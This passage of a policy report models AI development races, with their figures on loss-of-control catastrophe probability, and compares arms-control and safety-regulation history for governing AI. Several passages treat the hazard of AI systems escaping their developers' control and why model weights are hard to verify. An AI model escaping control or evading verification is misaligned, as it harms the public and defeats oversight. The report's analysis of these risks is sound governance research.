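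In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both showed restraint, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing throughout. A government might need only to convince each firm that the other will slow down too.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a lead before its rival responds. When progress is hidden, restraint in the middle range survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through evaluators working inside the company. Openness helps because the threat of a response deters cheating, but it does not guarantee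 restraint, since it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race however short the delay.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how large these effects could be in a race between three firms. The race runs from the first model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research into stronger models. The firm chooses the fraction of its total computing power that goes into stronger models, called its research share, and keeps it constant throughout the race.

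In Gan's model of three competing firms, operating a capable AI model and training a stronger one can both lead to a loss of control, and safety knowledge reduces both risks. Slower development gives that knowledge more time to grow but also prolongs exposure to the risks. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the final value of all three. A firm one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time without the lead.

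A firm accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For *N* firms it equals

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a firm values money that comes a month later), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. *N* multiplies *r* because each firm counts only 1/*N* of the danger it adds. With Gan's figures the hurdle is 8.3 per cent of cumulative hazard a month. Discounting supplies 0.25 points of this, the shared hazard 0.5 and the contest 7.5. A common rule, which sets one research share for all the firms, has a hurdle of only 0.25 per cent, because nobody can gain on anyone else and the rule counts the danger to every firm.

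| Situation | Research share | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each firm counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. But if each firm already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A firm that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize.

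Gan's common rule maximises the firms' joint earnings without counting the effects on customers or the victims of a catastrophe. The firms would therefore choose to take 69 months if they could make a binding agreement. The tiny research share is less drastic than it looks, because computing power is assumed to double every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over the period. But firms might buy fewer chips if they could hardly use them for research.

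Gan's probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of firms, from 53 per cent with two to 75 with three and 81 with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect winning to bring them a net loss. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, they do so because a firm that drops out still faces any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always speed up the race, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can then take more precautions. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry.

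### One careful firm, or audits for all

In Gan's model of three firms, if one firm cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down if one firm can credibly commit itself. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were somewhat smaller than Gan assumes, rivals would speed up in response to a little restraint.

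Gan also considers the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each firm still gains as much by speeding up. But if audits led every firm to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The firms would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. Under a common speed rule, the same safety share would reduce the probability to 4 per cent.

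This calculation covers only audits that end in a report. An auditor who could hold back a model until it met a standard would also slow the firm down.

In Gan's model, only a speed limit or complete openness brings firms to the coordinated pace. If every firm published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its work added. Real firms publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The hazard in the model also leaves out deliberate misuse, which open publication could make easier.

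### What Gan's numbers rest on

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of firms and a 40 per cent probability of catastrophe under strict safety rules. Gan then assumed that racing firms put half their computing power into stronger models, and set κ to produce that split. The model's result of 69 months depends on all of these judgments. The model shows what would have to be true for real firms to race this fast, not that they are doing so.

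No value of κ works if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. The calibration also fails if strict safety rules would still leave a probability of catastrophe above about 49 per cent, or if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from operating models and the rest from training new ones.

The lower limit on the probability of catastrophe matters most, because surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these are not directly comparable because the surveys do not assume development at full speed. If the danger at full speed were 10 per cent, a month's delay would reduce it too little to hold the firms back even without a prize, and discounting and the shared hazard would push them beyond a 50 per cent research share. At 25 per cent the calibration works,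 but the contest accounts for only 44 per cent of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal, compared with 65 per cent in the main case. A regulator who thinks the danger is modest should therefore worry relatively more about the shared hazard.

### What a year's delay can buy

A government that fears a foreign rival may accept a delay of one year but not four. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) represents this pressure with a 12-month deadline instead of modeling the rival. In the model, a regulator promises that the danger in any month will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late.

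The two promises can conflict. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety research. The research would therefore take about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline, which must also cover development. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, it is impossible to keep both promises.

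Gan proposes that a firm spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its normal development path a year late. By then its computing power will have quadrupled, so work that would have used half of its capacity will use only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The firm can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service.

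The common rule with the same 12-month limit left a probability of 47 per cent, mainly because it held safety research at 5 per cent of computing power. A year's delay helps far more if firms use it for safety research.

### Too fast even without a race

A firm with no competitors could still move too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may prove harmful and that some industries could not then give up. Gradual adoption is best because it gives society time to learn about the danger. In their example, which assumes a 20 per cent chance of a disaster at some point, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology would also do more damage.

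Firms adopt sooner than this because they count only the damage that falls on themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax equal to the rest of the expected damage. Where officials cannot set a separate tax for each industry, they can bar the technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen. The argument concerns the use of AI across the economy, so its timescale of decades is not comparable with Gan's timescale of months. It does imply that merging all the developers into one firm would end the race, but that the firm would still ignore the public's losses.

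### Whether safety can win customers

Competition could also make firms safer if customers preferred careful ones. In the two-firm game, extra sales worth more than 14 to a careful firm would have the same effect as the fine. A participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, argued that developers need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. The race models largely leave out this possibility. In Gan's model, firms earn nothing from customers during the race and in some cases allocate no computing power to serving them, which few real companies could afford.

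Competition does give developers a reason to fix faults that hurt the buyer. A bank will not keep paying for a model that leaks its records or deletes its files, and a developer known for such faults will lose business to its rivals. Competition may correct these problems faster than a regulator would.

Customers give developers much less reason to make a model safe when the harm falls on other people. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters gains nothing from its refusal to help a stranger make a pathogen, and may find the safeguards a nuisance. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that the most harmful uses can even be the most attractive. Disinformation made with AI, for instance, could damage democracy while earning money for social media companies.

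Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview, so competition does not rule out all restraint. But customers have no influence over models that a developer uses only internally, and when they buy a product they can reward only the precautions they can check. Published results from independent audits would help them check, but the White House accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

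## Arms races between states and how long controls took

No authority can fine a rival state for breaking safety rules the way a government can fine a firm. States in a race accept only the limits that each prefers to having none. Past arms races therefore give some idea of how long rivals take to restrain themselves. One way to measure the delay is to count the time from a weapon's first test or entry into service until the start of a control that the main rivals mostly keep for at least ten years.

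### Battleships

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose speed and number of heavy guns made older battleships obsolete. Germany was already building a fleet to put pressure on Britain. It added ships of the new type to its programme that year and moved to four large ships a year in 1908. After public alarm in 1909, Britain responded with a huge building programme.

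Britain and Germany tried to agree on a limit but failed. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912 to explore a deal. In 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, the historian Dirk Bönker argues that such talks had no chance of success. Britain wanted a cheaper way to keep a clear lead, and Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral behind the German fleet, could block any agreement that conceded that lead. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, publicly offered Germany a pause in battleship building three times before 1914. The International Churchill Society (2015) considers these offers earnest, while Bönker dismisses the talk of "naval holidays" as propaganda. Whatever Churchill intended, a pause would have preserved Britain's lead. Britain entered the war with 45 of the new ships in service or under construction, against Germany's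 26.

The war eliminated the German fleet, but the United States and Japan kept building and Britain had to try to match them. The three came to terms because the race was straining their budgets, the American public wanted disarmament, and Britain could expect to finish third if the race went on, according to Tadashi Nakatani's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021). Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed that they build no battleships for ten years, scrap those under construction and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. Japan's navy calculated that it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. Japan's chief delegate accepted 60 per cent in exchange for a ban on further fortification of many Pacific islands.

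The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of replacement battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Britain's scrapping list included Dreadnought itself, by then 15 years old. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each navy had to tell the others the size of a new ship when work began and when it ended. A shipyard could hardly hide a battleship for the years it took to build.

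The five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, and it took effect in August 1923. The drafters foresaw that technology would change, so they required a conference after eight years to consider amendments. But they did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies soon began competing to build those instead. Japan gave notice of termination in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

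### Poison gas

The first ban on chemical weapons came before the weapons themselves. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, agreed at The Hague on 29 July 1899 and reproduced by the ICRC, prohibited projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. It applied only in wars between states that had accepted it, and it lapsed if any other state joined the fighting.

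On 22 April 1915 German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, according to the EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* notes that the gas came from cylinders in the trenches, so the attack did not violate the wording of the ban, which covered projectiles. According to the OPCW (2020), the organisation that now polices chemical weapons, the armies had released some 124,200 tonnes of chemical agents by the end of the war, killing more than 90,000 soldiers.

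The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas by any method, but states could still make and store it. *Chemical Weapons*, a history by the UN disarmament office, adds that many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so the protocol was largely a promise not to use gas first. Armies did not use gas on European battlefields in the Second World War, when each side could expect retaliation, but they did use it in Asia. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, by which time about 25 states were developing chemical weapons.

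Governments then spent 12 years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they signed in January 1993 and which took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans development, production and storage as well as use, and lets international inspectors check compliance. It also avoids the drafting mistake of 1899 by counting any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a suitable type and quantity. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine, but an army can't put it in a shell or in a cylinder meant for an enemy trench. The definition also covers toxic compounds invented later.

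According to UNODA, member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, and the OPCW had verified the destruction. Syria's case shows why the limit to declared stockpiles matters. Syria joined in 2013, after a chemical attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and by January 2016 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of everything it had declared. But international investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017.

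### From the Baruch Plan to the test ban

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Eleven months later, on 14 June 1946, the American negotiator Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to control the technology worldwide. An international authority would run the facilities and hold the materials needed to make atomic weapons. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the weapons and then discuss how to check compliance.

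The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months of debate. Throughout, the United States refused to give up its bombs until controls existed, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. On 31 December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

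Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, but in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period from 1944 to 1951, draws the more hopeful lesson that radical schemes for control can win broad support. This happened in Washington, where an international atomic monopoly became official policy, but the plan also needed Soviet agreement.

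Efforts to stop nuclear tests began in May 1955. Open-air tests spread radioactive debris around the world, and in 1959 scientists found it in wheat and milk in the northern United States. The main obstacle to a ban was underground testing, which outsiders could not always distinguish from earthquakes without visiting the site. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated their nuclear forces.

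The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments into trying again. In July 1963 their negotiators dropped underground tests from the ban, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished in 12 days. The treaty took effect on 10 October, and its text is in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. It greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race, because both sides kept testing underground.

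The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that those members do not divert material from civilian reactors. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their own long-range missiles on 26 May 1972. One agreement allowed each country to defend only two areas against missile attack, and another froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. A State Department account, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, describes intensive research into ways of checking compliance without entering the other country. By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos, so each side could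 count the other's launchers. Both promised not to interfere with this surveillance or deliberately conceal anything from it.

### The missile gap

Fear of a rival can drive a race even if the rival is far behind. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched the first satellite. American intelligence concluded that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis, according to a declassified CIA study (1975).

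The forecasts that followed were far too high. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36, but the Soviet Union had only two. In September 1961, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) used new evidence to sharply lower the estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The CIA study calls the episode an information gap, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed late that year.

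The race continued even after better information became available. The United States went on building until 1967, when it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union, by then trying to close a real American lead, had around 1,500 intercontinental missiles on land by 1972. The false estimates were only part of the cause, since weapons programmes also had supporters in the armed forces, industry and Congress. But Soviet secrecy clearly made the problem worse. It kept the Americans from seeing how weak the Soviet Union was, so they built more missiles to counter a threat that did not exist. The Soviet Union also refused the inspections that a full test ban required, partly to protect that secrecy.

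### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads, known as a MIRV, can strike several targets. The United States first flight-tested one in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. The talks that produced the 1972 limits opened in November 1969, so negotiators had a chance to stop the new weapon early. They limited launchers instead, so an American missile with three warheads counted the same as a Soviet missile with one.

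Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that his country had not yet begun to test such missiles when the Americans were ready to deploy them. Arms Control Wonk (2009), an arms control blog, reproduces a passage from his memoirs in which Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, jokes that the Soviets are clever to suggest banning something only the Americans have. Each government proposed a ban that it could expect the other to reject. The American proposal required on-site inspection, while the Soviet one would have stopped production and deployment but allowed the tests that Soviet engineers still needed.

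The American lead soon disappeared. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that President Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet programme would move. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* says that the Soviet Union had far surpassed the United States by the early 1980s. In 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought more in 1969 and 1970 about the consequences. Arms Control Wonk (2016) disputes this, arguing that everyone involved knew that warhead numbers would rise steeply. If so, the United States foresaw the harm and preferred to keep its lead, so this was not a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can foresee the harm in time.

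The delay also made a ban harder to verify. Before deployment, each side could have watched for the other's test flights. Afterwards, satellites could detect a silo but not count the warheads on the missile inside. Potter (1977) rejects as a myth the common belief that the chance of a verifiable ban had passed by 1970. Later events partly support him. The START I treaty, which took effect in December 1994, limited warheads and let inspectors count them by looking under missiles' nose cones, but by then each side had deployed thousands.

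### Inspectors at the factory gate

Mikhail Gorbachev accepted serious on-site inspection in 1987, after Soviet governments had refused it for four decades. On 8 December that year, he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had proposed a comprehensive system of checks in March. By July, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side had agreed in principle to exchange data and to let inspectors count its missiles and watch their destruction.

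The two states had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991. FAS puts the Soviet share at 1,846, and American inspectors observed every Soviet elimination. From July 1988, each country also had up to 30 inspectors living outside a missile plant in the other, where they checked vehicles as they left. The Americans were at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The Americans insisted on this monitoring because the Votkinsk factory had built the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* calls the monitoring the most unusual part of the treaty.

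*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who should have the authority to stop an AI system, cites these inspections as proof that rivals can check each other. The inspections are a good precedent for intrusive checks, but they depended on a Soviet leader who wanted better relations and lower military spending. They ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* records American concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

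### Orbit and disease

Two other treaties banned weapons before they had become central to either superpower's forces, but only one of the bans held. Western governments proposed limits on military uses of space in 1957, just before the first satellite was launched, and the Outer Space Treaty took effect ten years later, on 10 October 1967. It forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. Agreement was comparatively easy because neither side had stationed nuclear weapons in orbit, and missiles on the ground could hit the same targets more cheaply. The treaty does not provide for inspecting satellites. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could fly part of an orbit before descending, which American officials accepted as legal because it would not complete the orbit.

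The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and storage of biological weapons, but its drafters created no inspection body. A state that suspected another of a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which outwardly made vaccines and other civilian medical products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued. The United States had given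 up its biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet programme cannot be explained as a response to an American one, although some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

### Where the years went

| Weapon | First test or service | First attempt at control | First control that held | Lag in years | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleships | December 1906 | Anglo-German talks before 1914 | Washington treaty, August 1923 | 17 | Notices between navies |
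| Poison gas | April 1915 (large-scale use) | Hague declaration, 1899 | Chemical Weapons Convention, April 1997 | 82 | International inspectors |
| Nuclear tests above ground | July 1945 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Test ban, October 1963 | 18 | Detection from outside |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | July 1945 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, March 1970 | 25 | Inspectors at civilian sites |
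| Intercontinental missiles | August 1957 | Proposals in the 1960s | Limits on launchers, October 1972 | 15 | Satellites |
| Multiple warheads | August 1968 | Proposed bans, 1970 | START I, December 1994 | 26 | Satellites and inspectors |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | October 1957 (first satellite) | Western proposals, 1957 | Outer Space Treaty, October 1967 | 10 | Tracking from the ground |
| Biological weapons | No single date | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | None by this test (1975 convention broken) | – | None |

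The lags depend on what counts as the start and what counts as success. If the Geneva Protocol counts as an adequate control on gas, that lag shrinks to little more than a decade. The table also leaves out weapons that states have never managed to limit, so it makes arms control look faster than it has been.

Most of the delay came before the rivals wanted the same deal. Drafting took little of the time. The Washington conference lasted 12 weeks, and the final test ban talks took 12 days. The rivals came to want a deal in 1921 because of cost, in 1963 because they feared war, and in 1972 because the Soviet Union had caught up and satellites could be used to count missile launchers. Governments also reached agreement faster by asking for less. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests and the 1972 treaty did not cover warheads, and states kept competing in whatever each treaty left out.

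### What carries over to AI

A government can bind the AI companies in its own territory without a foreign rival's consent, as the EU has done, so the lags in the table are not forecasts for domestic safety standards. They matter more to a government that will impose strict limits only if its rival does the same. The shortest lag, ten years, is more than twice the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

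Britain in 1912 and the United States in 1970 had little interest in limits that would reduce their advantage, and the country with the best AI models may feel the same. The danger of guessing at a rival's strength probably also applies to AI, because outsiders cannot see the models that companies keep for internal use. A government that fears those models may push its own developers to go faster even when the rival is actually behind.

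AI hardware is in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training the largest models requires enormous, visible data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. Many of the steps in making those chips are each done by only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that the argument weakens if better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

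Software is much harder to count than missiles. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, just as they could show a silo but not the warheads inside. The states that signed the INF Treaty could destroy a missile and be sure it was gone, but a developer can delete one copy of a model's weights while another survives elsewhere. Inspectors at a gate would not notice a copy sent out over a network.

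Private companies build AI models, and millions of civilians use them. Private yards also built many battleships, but only navies bought them, so governments could end the trade by cancelling their orders. AI developers have other customers, and a limit would harm them and the developers' investors. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors visit commercial chemical plants while industry continues to make useful products. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation, shows how a state can hide a weapons programme behind civilian work when nobody has the right to inspect it.

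Visible suffering helped bring about several weapons controls. Gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers before the Geneva Protocol, and parents knew that fallout was in their children's milk before the test ban. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may cause no visible harm before governments have to act. The public might have no recognisable warning before an AI system escaped its developer's control.

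## Commercial races and the safety laws that followed

Commercial races are a closer precedent than arms races for domestic AI safety standards, because the competitors are subject to a government's laws. Steamboats, railways, medicines, cars and aircraft all killed Americans while their makers or operators competed on speed or novelty, and Congress eventually passed safety laws for each industry. How much the delay mattered depends on whether those laws saved lives, which is harder to establish than when they were passed.

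### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats began carrying paying passengers in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion followed in 1816. Crews kept up steam during passenger stops to save time. But the engine also drove the pumps that fed water to the boiler, so when the engine stopped, the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) report in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that most explosions happened at or near docks.

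Engineers did not know why boilers burst. Some thought the water inside split into hydrogen and oxygen. After about 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find the cause. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the main theories. Steamboat owners refused to help the Treasury's own investigators. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, says the owners insisted that the problem was none of the government's business, but *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) found no such claim in the Treasury secretary's letter.

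Congress acted in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law was weak. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who might know nothing about boilers, and the owner paid five dollars for each inspection. An owner whose boat passed through several districts could choose the most lenient inspector. Negligent captains and engineers could face manslaughter charges, but in the act's first ten years prosecutors brought only 18 cases and won nine. The act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever they stopped, which in some conditions may have set off explosions.

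A second act, in August 1852, put passenger steamboats under salaried inspectors and a board of nine supervisors who could write new rules. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and tested each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. A Senate committee had recommended many of the technical requirements 12 years earlier. Captains, pilots and engineers petitioned against the act because few boats were ready for it, but Scientific American suspected in *Action against the New Steamboat Law* that they really wanted it repealed. Within three years, owners of exempt boats were asking for inspections.

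The historian John Burke made this story famous in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), which presented federal regulation as the answer to a failed free market. Langlois and colleagues tested that account with new estimates of traffic and deaths on the western rivers. The table averages their yearly rates over five-year periods.

| Period | Explosion deaths per 100 million person-miles |
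|---|---|
| 1833–37, before the first act | 22 |
| 1839–43, after it | 8 |
| 1848–52, before the second act | 11 |
| 1853–57, after it | 2 |

Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, as boatbuilders improved boilers and pumps. A simple comparison ignores this trend and makes the act of 1838 look very successful, but Langlois and colleagues allowed for it and found that the act had no measurable effect. The second act did reduce explosions, which from 1853 to 1860 were about 63 per cent less frequent per mile than expected from the earlier trend. The gap narrowed from 77 per cent in the first year to 42 per cent in the last, so the act worked partly by bringing forward improvements that were already coming.

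Official figures showed a larger effect from the act. The inspectors counted 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years after it, against 1,571 in the five years before. Mashaw points out that the earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the later figure is doubled to adjust for this, deaths fell by about 60 per cent while traffic grew. An effective rule came 36 years after the first deadly explosion.

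### Railway couplers and brakes

American railwaymen joined freight cars by standing between them as they came together, guiding an iron link into place and dropping in a pin. They stopped trains by walking along the roofs of the moving cars and turning the brakes by hand. McDonald (1993) writes in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that employers often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost.

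Inventors developed remedies early. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* reports that Westinghouse's automatic brake was on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars in the United States by 1880. However, the brake did not suit long freight trains until he modified it in about 1887. Because railways constantly exchanged freight cars, a company gained little from a new coupler unless other companies bought compatible ones.

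The railways opposed safety laws because of the cost, while the unions campaigned for them. Several states then passed conflicting laws, and some railways began to prefer a single federal standard. In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which gave railways until January 1898 to fit power brakes and automatic couplers. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, later extended the deadline to August 1900, 29 years after a senator first called for a federal inquiry into railway deaths.

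McDonald's figures for accidents during coupling give these rates:

| Year | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1897 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 1901 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1908 | 0.7 | 11 |

The death rate from coupling had nearly halved before the original deadline. Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that the railways had begun fitting the equipment after 1888, partly because it made freight trains more productive. Injuries fell most steeply around the deadline, which suggests that the law made the slower companies catch up. From 1889 to 1901 the American death rate from coupling fell by 55 per cent and the British rate by 21 per cent, so general progress in railway work is unlikely to explain the whole American improvement. Yet American trainmen's death rate from all causes fell only from 8.5 to 7.4 per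 thousand, because most of the deaths had causes other than coupling.

### Medicines

By the early 1930s the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 plainly did not protect patients. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, describes an exhibition of harmful or useless products that were legal, including a radium tonic that slowly killed its users. A bill to replace the act then spent five years in Congress. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that by 1937 the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their disagreements, but it was still stalled.

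That autumn a Tennessee company launched a liquid form of sulfanilamide, then considered a wonder drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and had not tested the mixture for toxicity because no law required it to. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the deaths at 105. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. On 25 June 1938 President Roosevelt signed a law that required companies to show a new drug was safe before they sold it.

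A loophole in that law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West German patients had been taking since 1957. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept restarting the 60-day period by asking for more. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe malformations in babies. It had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the applicant had given samples to doctors, ostensibly for research.

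Of these cases, thalidomide is the strongest evidence that a rule made in advance can prevent a disaster. The drug reached rich countries in the same years, and the United States, the one whose law required safety data before sale, largely escaped harm. This also depended on Kelsey, since a less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out.

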